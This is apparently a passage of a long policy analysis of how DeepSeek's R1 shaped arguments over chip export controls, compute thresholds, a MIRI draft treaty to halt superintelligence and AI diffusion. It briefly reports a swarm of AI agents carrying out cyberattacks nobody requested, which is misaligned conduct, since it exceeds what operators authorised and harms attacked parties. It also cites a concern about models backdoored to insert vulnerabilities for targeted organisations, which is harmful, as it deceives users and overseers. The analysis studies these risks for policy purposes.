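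Amodei thought that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China would pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. Otherwise the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one because AI systems can help build better ones. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

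DeepSeek's success strengthens this argument in one way. Chip controls would matter little if Chinese developers lacked the skill to use the chips. Amodei describes DeepSeek's staff as very talented engineers, and the better a rival's engineers are, the more there is to gain by denying them the chips they still lack.

Amodei's own figures imply a limit on how long a unipolar world could last. Suppose the decisive model takes a million chips, the bottom of his range. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as he guesses, the same model would take 250,000 chips a year later and about 62,000 after two years, not far above the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. Catching up would take China longer than this, because part of the fourfold fall comes from better chips, which the controls would keep out. In a ChinaTalk interview soon afterwards, Amodei said that the United States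 should aim for a two-year gap and that a longer one wasn't feasible. His plan therefore depends on what the leader manages to do within about two years.

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* describes Amodei as offering a choice between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. Amodei says he wants to prevent military dominance and does not want to deny China the benefits of AI. In the interview, he suggested that American companies could sell China access to their models for uses such as drug development and block requests about weapons.

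### Whether DeepSeek had shown that the controls failed

Amodei answered that officials never designed the controls to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He also took DeepSeek's reported mix of chips as a sign that the controls worked, reasoning that without them the company would probably have owned only H100s.

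The second point is weak. Nobody has confirmed the mix of chips, and the H800 did DeepSeek's work about as well as the H100, so having many H800s is little evidence of hardship. The first point has held up better. American prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, so smuggling on that scale seems to attract attention, though perhaps too late.

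Chinese companies could also openly rent chips abroad. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this worried him less than their owning chips, because American suppliers can cut off a renter at once, while an owner can keep training new models. He thought the United States would eventually have to stop the rentals, but it did not try to until November 2026.

### A narrower case for the controls

Heim and Huang study export controls and do not argue for a race. Like Amodei, they expected larger developers to use DeepSeek's methods on more chips, and so thought Americans should be "very glad" that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

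Heim and Huang expected much less from the controls than Amodei did, mainly that they would slow the whole Chinese industry and limit its ability to serve customers. The effect on national security depends on how the AI is used. Mass surveillance takes a lot of computing, so a shortage of chips could be a real barrier to it, while a single user who needs one copy of a model would hardly notice. Heim and Huang thought capabilities would inevitably spread anyway, but that the controls would delay this and governments should use the time to build defences against harmful uses of AI.

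Amodei's argument depends on China falling short of a threshold during a few critical years. Heim and Huang's depends only on China having fewer chips than it otherwise would. That makes it harder to refute, and a Chinese model near the frontier does little to weaken it.

Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* also recommends stronger controls but treats open Chinese models as the new problem. It warns that people could build schools' software or critical infrastructure on models with hidden faults. A developer could train a model to write secure code for most users but insert vulnerabilities for particular organisations, and testers might miss them. The commentary therefore recommends keeping Chinese open models out of critical American systems, which chip controls cannot do.

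### The "Sputnik moment"

Other observers compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957. The comparison suggests that America should respond by building faster.

In *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Yasir Atalan rejected the "Sputnik moment" label but kept much of the advice that came with it. He pointed out that Sputnik owed little to American technology, while DeepSeek still relied on American chips, and that the two countries' researchers build on each other's published work. But he warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a Sputnik moment unless the United States "doubled down" on AI infrastructure and encouraged open-source development. He also wanted to replace blanket export controls with more targeted ones, because he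 thought limits on sales to some 150 countries would push them towards China or into building their own industries.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up leaves less time to make the technology safe. Export controls widen the gap without reducing that time, so he preferred to rely on them as far as possible, though he expected some acceleration to be necessary too.

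President Trump has leaned towards building AI faster. In September 2026 he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, a Reuters report in The Standard. But he was also willing to sell China H200 chips. A government that builds faster while selling its rival good chips may stay ahead, but it gives up some of the lead that Amodei wants to widen.

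### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Critics argued that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to do more with less compute. Atalan made a mild version of this argument, writing that companies without access to the best chips will find their own ways to innovate.

Judging by V3's methods, the export controls probably explain some of DeepSeek's cleverest engineering but not much of its low cost. With H100s, DeepSeek would have had less reason to write its DualPipe scheduler. But DualPipe mainly let the slower chips keep up, and most of the saving seems to have come from V3's mixture of experts, a design Google had used in large models before the controls existed.

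Amodei replied that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies", so scarcity could not have been the main reason for its innovations. His argument rests on the unconfirmed estimate that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. If it had far fewer, the critics' view that scarcity drove the innovations would be more plausible.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, both at the RAND Corporation, answered the critics in a commentary for The Wire China in early 2025. They noted that American companies also work constantly to make models cheaper. They conceded that a shortage of chips may encourage efficiency, but argued that it also limits experiments, and that startups with few chips would lead the field if shortages helped on balance. They also blamed the Commerce Department for taking until October 2023 to ban the H800, although it had realised within a month that its October 2022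 rule had a gap. If it had moved sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which calculate about 6.7 times more slowly than H100s.

Advocates of a Western lead differ somewhat on how much a lack of chips held DeepSeek back. Lin and Heim call access to chips its primary constraint and quote Liang's complaint about the embargo, while Amodei says the company was not much worse off than its American rivals. Both views can be right if DeepSeek had already bought more than enough chips to train V3 and Liang was worried about growing further. But in that case V3 is almost no evidence on whether scarcity produces innovation, because DeepSeek wasn't yet short of chips when it trained the model.

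The years since are a better test, and Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) says that Chinese innovations have not made up for the lack of compute. It argues that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, so a lead in compute produces a lead in methods. The earlier evidence from Epoch AI and from Sanderson and colleagues supports this argument, but Barnett found that researchers had invented many improvements with very few chips.

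Critics can also argue that the controls spurred China's chip industry. Nvidia, which would profit from lifting the controls, says that every sale it loses in China creates demand for Huawei. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that Chinese chips would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years, but he considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Much of the dispute depends on when decisive AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2040 could accept all of Amodei's facts and still think that the controls delay China only briefly while creating a permanent competitor.

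### Amodei's plan before and after R1

| Text | What Amodei or Anthropic wants done about China's compute | What the lead is for, and how long it should be |
|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Block or delay access to chips and chipmaking equipment | Military superiority and a stronger coalition; even a temporary lead would do |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Keep China from getting millions of chips | A commanding position, which might become lasting |
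| Interview with ChinaTalk, early 2025 | The same, and ban the H20 | Time for safety work; two years at most |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Stop smuggling, the use of offshore data centres and distillation | Power to set the rules for AI; 12 to 24 months |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Sell no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and stop the same workarounds | Room for democracies to slow down; "as large as possible" |

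Before R1, Amodei had not said how long a delay would have to be to be worthwhile. In the interview he imagined a two-year lead in which the United States might use six months to make its own systems safe. He thought that if the United States and China were level, neither would dare to stop for safety, so he saw the export controls as a way to give the United States time for that work.

Distillation also became far more important to his case. In January 2025 he took no position on whether DeepSeek had used American models' outputs. According to the Brazilian report *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he wrote in a letter that July that distillation lets China build much better models than its chips would normally allow, and so get round part of the chip ban. He had called open weights "mostly a red herring" in the interview, but in the letter he described open models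 as potentially riskier than closed ones because safeguards are hard to apply to them. He added that Anthropic had never proposed banning them.

Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's 2026 paper treats China's weak chip production as a fact, but the American lead in compute as something policymakers can lose if they leave loopholes open. Amodei had already called for this concentration of compute in 2024, and after R1 he and Anthropic spent much more effort explaining how governments could keep it.

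### Two texts from the spring of 2025

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They proposed that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. This plan requires the projects to be visible, but it doesn't require China to be short of chips, since deterrence is only needed against projects that could succeed. They also wanted governments to track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, largely to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors, and they worried about America's dependence on chips made in Taiwan. They therefore relied on Western control of advanced chips, but doubted that it was secure because of Taiwan's position.

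*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the following month, is more specific. In it, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026, and its leading company is about six months behind the American leader. The Chinese government then gathers the country's chips into one project and steals an American model. The authors meant the scenario as a forecast and a warning, and they did not recommend a race. The six-month lag is close to what evaluators measured in 2026, though the authors could have reached it by assuming that the early 2025 gap would persist. As in Aschenbrenner's essays, the Chinese project catches up by theft, and a shortage of chips keeps it from taking the lead on its own.

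### Did the chip gap open, and did the models follow?

In a January 2025 footnote, Amodei put the gap in chips between DeepSeek and the major American companies at two- to threefold and predicted that export controls would make it grow greatly. It has almost certainly done so, though the two estimates that support this compare different things. The Institute for Progress puts the leading American companies' advantage over the Chinese ones at 16-fold. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

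He also predicted that the crossover would soon end and fewer companies would be able to make good reasoning models. This was mostly wrong. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all make them, and Chinese models have generally stayed four to eight months behind. The WeirdML results support only a weaker version of his claim, that R1 came unusually close.

If training gets ten times cheaper each year, the lag formula gives a lag of about five months for a 2.5-fold gap in compute and about 14 months for a 16-fold gap. The gap in chips grew roughly as Amodei expected, but the gap between models barely changed. Anthropic attributes the discrepancy to smuggled and rented chips and to distillation, though it is uncertain how much these helped the models.

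The explanation could become hard to disprove, because advocates can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame loopholes if they don't. Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead can at least be checked. If the new limits on rented chips and the defences against distillation largely succeed and Chinese models still trail by only six months in 2028, it will be hard to argue that the gap in chips decides the gap in models.

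Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that cheap Chinese models threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rules that weaken Chinese developers would therefore help both companies. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but the commercial interest is a reason to check the company's claims against outside measurements. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Repeated measurements of general ability show no such narrowing.

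Chinese state media have the opposite interest. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily cited DeepSeek and Kimi K3 in saying that the American restrictions had apparently failed. Anthropic points out that executives at Chinese AI companies complain about the shortage of chips, and it suspects that officials call the controls futile in order to influence American policy. Anthropic chose which executives to quote, but Liang has also said that chips are short, and DeepSeek said so on its price page for V4.

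### How far a leader can slow down

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to use America's lead to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He does not want to halt training.

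Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reads him the same way. But Amodei also writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and a lead of four to eight months is too short to provide that. Either the lead has to grow or China has to slow down as well, and he asks for both. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he urges Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres.

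The limit may be looser than he thinks. The ChinaTalk article on what would happen if American AI slowed down argues that a month's delay need not shorten the lead by a month, because Chinese companies follow so closely behind American ones. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for new models to learn from. A cap on American compute would shorten the lead more. By the lag formula, again with training getting ten times cheaper a year, halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three and a half months, more than half of a six-month lead. If the article's argument is right, the follower's dependence on the leader, which Anthropic treats as a threat, also makes it safer for the leader to slow down.

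Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but he doubts that a bigger lead is always safer. Amodei doesn't say which capabilities the lead has to cover, or how a better model becomes a military advantage without factories, energy and supply chains to match. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to gain an overwhelming advantage, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects first. This is a serious objection to wanting a lead "as large as possible", because a larger lead would allow a longer slowdown but would also be more likely to provoke an attack.

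The request for chip controls may also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily objected to a global safety framework that excluded China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic's reason is that China is more likely to negotiate productively with a country far ahead of it. The United States has not had a lead of that size since R1, so nobody yet knows whether this is true.

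## How advocates of a halt read the episode

Cheaper training threatens a halt more than an effort to stay ahead. A country trying to stay ahead can tolerate a rival that catches up a year later, if a year is long enough to make use of the lead, but a halt fails the first time anyone builds the system it was meant to prevent. Advocates of a halt nevertheless kept compute limits at the centre of their plans after R1. They added rules to protect the limits from efficiency gains and came to treat those gains as a reason to hurry.

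The most detailed result is a draft treaty from the technical governance team at MIRI, the institute that published Barnett and Scher's halt plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would keep everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

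### Limits set against DeepSeek's models

The draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to disclose its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before starting. Smaller runs would need no permission.

MIRI explains the ceiling by comparing it with DeepSeek's models. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 about 4 × 10^24, both above the ceiling, so nobody could lawfully train either again. MIRI describes the ceiling as a little below R1's compute, though it is only a quarter of that amount, and estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars.

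MIRI doesn't think existing models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but it would still ban them because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Scaling laws can't be used to work out the amount, because they assume fixed algorithms and data. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also expected a year or two to pass before any treaty took effect, during which the same compute would come to produce a better model.

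Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft treaty also set its moratorium line at 10^24. If training gets three times more efficient each year, then by the time MIRI chose the same number, a run of that size was equivalent to a 2023 run about nine times as large. In that sense, MIRI's ceiling is looser than Miotti's.

The draft treaty does close one loophole that V3 illustrates. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and a treaty that counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation would halve the official size of such a run. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers doesn't reduce a run's official size.

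A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that existed before the treaty. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so governments can't recall them and can only try to limit how much people improve them. R1-Zero's run took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and R1's own about 5 × 10^22, based on the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported and assuming its chips worked as fast as they had in V3's pretraining. The treaty would have banned R1-Zero's run and let inspectors approve R1's. The FLOP estimates are rough, since Epoch AI's total for R1 implies several times more compute for this stage. But a somewhat more efficient version of DeepSeek's method would fit under the limit.

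### Sixteen chips and two years

Limits on operations work only if inspectors can find the computers. The draft would therefore require governments to move every cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long training runs would take on a hidden cluster of that size. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in 730 days. V3's chips ran at only about a sixth of their 8-bit speed, and at that rate the larger run would take six years.

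This margin shrinks as training takes less compute. The table applies the formula for catch-up progress to the draft's ceiling, using the threefold rate the draft relies on, Scher's own later estimate of 20, and his highest average of about 60. The last column uses 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in about a day.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10^24 run begun two years later is worth today | Time until today's 10^24 result needs only 10^22 | Time until it needs only 10^20 |
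|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 20-fold | 4 × 10^26 | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

After two years of progress, a hidden 16-chip cluster running for 730 days could do the equivalent of 9 of today's runs at the ceiling if efficiency triples each year, or 400 if it rises twentyfold. The first is a little over twice the compute of R1, and the second is a hundred times R1. At the twentyfold rate, within about eighteen months anyone could also do a run equal to today's ceiling without reporting it. The faster rates probably overstate how quickly the compute needed for dangerous capabilities would fall, but the draft's safety margin depends heavily on which rate is right.

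### Restricting research as well as chips

Some advocates of a halt concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think a halt can't last unless governments do it. If governments limited only chips, AI would keep improving through better algorithms. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer cut the operations needed about 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and the next jump might come with little warning.

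The draft would restrict research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The authors cite as a precedent America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it.

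A cap on cluster size could not stop this research. Barnett, who also worked on the draft, had found that researchers could have made about half of the improvements behind Llama 3 and V3 with eight H100s, a cluster too small for the treaty to monitor. The draft would therefore have governments interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

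DeepSeek shows how such a list could miss important people. In 2022, a regulator would have had little reason to interview engineers at High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund. A chip register would have included the fund, which had been buying Nvidia chips by the thousand, so each kind of monitoring can catch some of what the other misses.

### The United States and China together

The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. That body's director could tighten the compute limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

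The draft abandons the assumption that only Western actors hold the compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they estimate that the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years. R1 made it harder to imagine Washington halting its own companies and enforcing the halt abroad by withholding chips.

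The other part of the premise, that chip production is concentrated, still holds. So few companies design and make the chips that inspectors could track new ones. The authors mention that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. This matters less for a treaty that China has signed than for export controls, because inspectors could visit SMIC's factories as well as TSMC's. A halt needs the factories to be few and open to inspection, but they can be in any country.

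### Moving the threshold

Earlier in 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) had proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop training above some limit. One of its authors is from PauseAI. The controls include compute caps built into chips, a global register of chip owners, and limits on chip production and export. Most of these mechanisms come from earlier MIRI work, so the two proposals are not independent evidence that compute controls would succeed.

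Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly, guided by broad tests of capability. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any earlier model, the panel would lower the threshold. For example, if a new model needed half the compute, a limit of 10^25 FLOP might fall to 5 × 10^24.

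Distillation would be a problem for this method. A small model trained on a stronger one's answers can score well after very little training. If the panel counts only the small model's compute, one such model could lower the threshold a lot. If it also counts the compute behind the stronger model, the threshold hardly moves, although anyone with access to the stronger model's answers can now do the same with little compute. The recommended safety margin is large because tests are imprecise, but it doesn't settle which compute to count.

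Caps built into chips would also take time to develop. The MIRI draft cites an estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could resist a competent state. Chips already sold, such as DeepSeek's H800s, would not have these mechanisms unless somebody retrofitted them.

Thresholds still have some use after R1, because the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable systems. A threshold that moves with the frontier can still identify the leading companies. It is much worse at keeping a particular dangerous capability out of reach, because the compute needed for that capability falls every year. DeepSeek's efficiency is therefore less of a problem for governments that want only to slow the leading companies than for governments that want to prevent a specific kind of system forever.

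### Does a close contest favour a truce?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, drew the opposite conclusion from Amodei about China's progress. They imagine a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has ten miles to go, might reasonably run, but two runners who both start ten miles out should agree to cancel the race.

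For example, suppose a country values dominating the world at 1, the status quo at 0 and being dominated at minus 10. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which is better than the 0 it would get from a truce. At 50 per cent, racing is worth minus 4.5. With these values, the country should race only if its chance of winning is above about 91 per cent.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI races have momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last because better AI speeds up further progress. They answer that momentum favours racing only for a country already well ahead, because when two countries are level, an extra step gains little and the rival can match it. Their answer is less convincing if one side expects a breakthrough that the other can't quickly copy.

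Amodei had told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level, neither would dare to stop for safety. He can agree with Goldstein and Salib about what the countries want and still disagree with them about whether either could check that the other had stopped. Being level makes a truce attractive to both countries if inspection is reliable, but otherwise it makes cheating more tempting, because even a small secret project could decide the race.

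Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory with two chief executives, one from each country, and an equal split of its tax revenue. They do not want to halt AI. They think each government would only need to be sure that the joint laboratory had the best model in the world, because the most powerful systems will need large, conspicuous facilities. This reasoning depends on the scale claim, which has held up so far. But an arrangement that monitors only the best models would miss a smaller developer that reaches a dangerous level a year later.

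### Safety rules and the compute lead

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a more modest argument for people worried about China. He accepts the race as a given and estimates what safety rules would cost. He guesses that testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost a company $25 million, while training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that the full cost, including delay and paperwork, would be nearer 1 per cent of the cost of training. He allows another 1 per cent for the next round of rules. Adding 2 per cent to costs would reduce a tenfold American lead in compute to about 9.8-fold.

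By the lag formula, a 2 per cent loss causes a delay of three to five days if training gets four to ten times cheaper a year. The delay would be about the same if the advantage in compute were twofold instead of tenfold, so Alexander's conclusion doesn't depend on his estimate of the lead. He thinks a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years, but Chinese models have trailed by four to eight months.

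The size of the lead matters more when he compares safety rules with chip sales. He argues that relaxing export controls could cut the American advantage to about twofold. Under the formula, going from tenfold to twofold would lose the United States eight to fourteen months, far more than any safety rule he considers. He concludes that people who oppose safety rules for fear of China but support selling it chips have their priorities backwards.

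None of this shows that America could safely halt on its own, and Alexander doesn't claim it could. He replies that even PauseAI mainly wants a treaty that binds China too. He warns in a footnote that a treaty freezing only AI models could let China spend the pause catching up in chipmaking and come out stronger, since the United States is ahead in building AI while China is still learning to make the chips. He thinks a fair treaty would have to limit Chinese chip development, compensate the United States, or wait five to ten years.

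The MIRI draft takes the first of these routes. It restricts research on chip design and manufacturing, requires both Council members to approve transfers of chipmaking equipment, and allows caps on yearly production. These rules mainly protect inspection, but they would also preserve China's disadvantage in chips. In exchange, China would gain a veto and an end to the American lead in models. Beijing might not consider that a good bargain while Huawei's output is growing.

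### How little compute might be enough

Scher and colleagues also admit that their treaty depends on training staying expensive. In explaining the thresholds, MIRI calls the ceiling a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the treaty. One commenter thought 10^20 might be enough and said planners should not count on enforcing a limit that low, because a single H100 could reach it in 27 hours.

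No developer has come close to the frontier with that little compute, and all the evidence of falling compute requirements concerns capabilities that someone had already reached with much more. But Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than AI models do, so methods much more efficient than today's probably exist. The table's last column shows how soon ordinary progress alone could reduce the compute needed for today's 10^24 result to that level. This would take more than eight years at the threefold rate and about three at the twentyfold rate. A halt could therefore last decades only if research restrictions worked almost perfectly, or if superintelligence needed far more than 10^24 to begin with.

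In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives efficiency gains as one of the main reasons to act early. He cites rates of improvement from 3x to 60x a year and judges continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, since governments can't make people forget a method. He thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model could be trained on one consumer graphics card.

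He also worries about models that are already trained. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and the weights of leading open models take up about a terabyte. If a company like DeepSeek published a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors could not find everyone running it. A legal ban would deter most companies and hosting services, but not a determined group. An unreleased model would also be a problem, because no government can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

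The MIRI draft lets people run existing models, on the grounds that models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. By September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI. If he is right, a treaty would already need to monitor how chips run models as well as how they train them, and the authors expect running to be much harder to monitor than training.

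### Training spread over many sites

The claim that compute can be controlled depends on large clusters being easy to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which falls in the uncertain part of this range.

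A developer might also spread one run over many small sites, which is why the draft limits a cluster's memory as well as its speed. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds by simulation that distributed training could exceed the proposed thresholds on hardware below the monitoring limits. Rahman works at MIRI, which advocates a halt, and proposes memory limits, chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections to restore monitoring.

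*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that training happens at large, identifiable sites "increasingly fragile" and warns that it could erode within a decade. It also reports that nobody knows how far training without such sites can keep up with the frontier. For now, the problem is therefore worse for a treaty with a ceiling far below the frontier than for rules aimed at the largest companies. The paper also relays a more radical objection from a critic named Mueller, that AI compute is just distributed computing and controlling it would mean controlling all of the world's computer networks. This is overstated as long as advanced chips come from a few factories, because a government can count chips as they leave the factory without watching every network. But the objection does apply to chips that have already been sold.

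DeepSeek's history casts doubt on another of the treaty's tools. The draft suggests connecting monitored chips with slow cables, so that they can run models but not train them. America's 2022 export rule also relied on limiting the speed of links between chips, and DeepSeek wrote software that worked around the limit. The treaty's cables would presumably be much slower than the H800's links, but the draft says only that the method suits the algorithms of 2025.

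### The price of each tightening

Tightening the rules each time training needs less compute brings more people under them. California's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP affects a few very large companies. The EU's threshold is 10^25. MIRI proposes a ceiling of 10^24, and its limit on clusters would also affect universities. A commenter told MIRI that politicians might dismiss thresholds so far below those in existing law. MIRI replied that it had focused on safety analysis and left political feasibility aside.

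Barnett describes the same problem between countries. As more of them develop AI, more governments have to agree. As permitted clusters get smaller, inspections become more intrusive, and states may refuse to open military sites. He takes some comfort from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Unlike AI, nuclear weapons didn't become several times easier to build each year during the negotiations.

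Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty yet. MIRI suggests reaching it in stages, starting with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and then sharing information about large training runs. If this took five years, even at the threefold annual rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could by then do what took about 240 times as much compute at the start. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and so persuade still more people to accept it.

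Barnett argues that governments should deal first with changes they can't undo later. He considers the spread of chips difficult to reverse, whereas leaders who refuse inspections can change their minds. He wants governments to track chips now, tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment and steer small buyers towards renting computing time instead of owning hardware, which would keep most chips in a few large data centres. He also says nobody can tell where the point of no return lies. This makes his warning hard to check, since a year in which nothing goes wrong doesn't show that governments still have time.

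Some of these measures would suit Amodei as well, and Alexander notes that the same location tags on chips could help both catch smugglers and enforce an international pause. The two camps' interests diverge on renting. The American rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips, as Amodei had wanted, and the companies responded by planning to buy more from Chinese suppliers. That may widen the American lead, but it also moves computing power from foreign data centres that the United States can inspect to Chinese ones that it can't, at least until China signs a treaty.

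## How advocates of diffusion read the episode

People who expected AI to spread despite efforts to restrict it, or hoped it would, took DeepSeek's rise as proof that nobody should have planned around concentrated compute. Advocates of a lead and of a halt both treated it as something for governments to contain. Rinehart (2025) made the case for diffusion most plainly in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, written on 27 January 2025, the day of the Nvidia sell-off. It describes DeepSeek as a challenge to the assumption that frontier AI takes enormous computing resources that only well-funded Western companies have. Later writers extended the argument to laws based on operation counts and to the idea that compute is a measure of danger.

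### The first commentaries

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites as his main evidence that V3 matched GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $5.5 million, when OpenAI had spent $80 million to $100 million on GPT-4. That is a 15- to 18-fold saving, but V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. At Amodei's rate of a fourfold drop per year, costs would have fallen about 11-fold in that time. V3 was also better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did beat the trend, though by much less than 15- to 18-fold.

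Rinehart inferred that countries with skilled engineers and few chips, such as Russia, Iran and Pakistan, might now be able to build sophisticated AI. None of the close followers that evaluators measured in 2026 comes from those countries. DeepSeek had thousands of Nvidia chips, so it was not short of them in the way those countries are. Rinehart rejects the follower claim but not the scale claim. He concedes that going beyond the frontier might still take massive computing resources.

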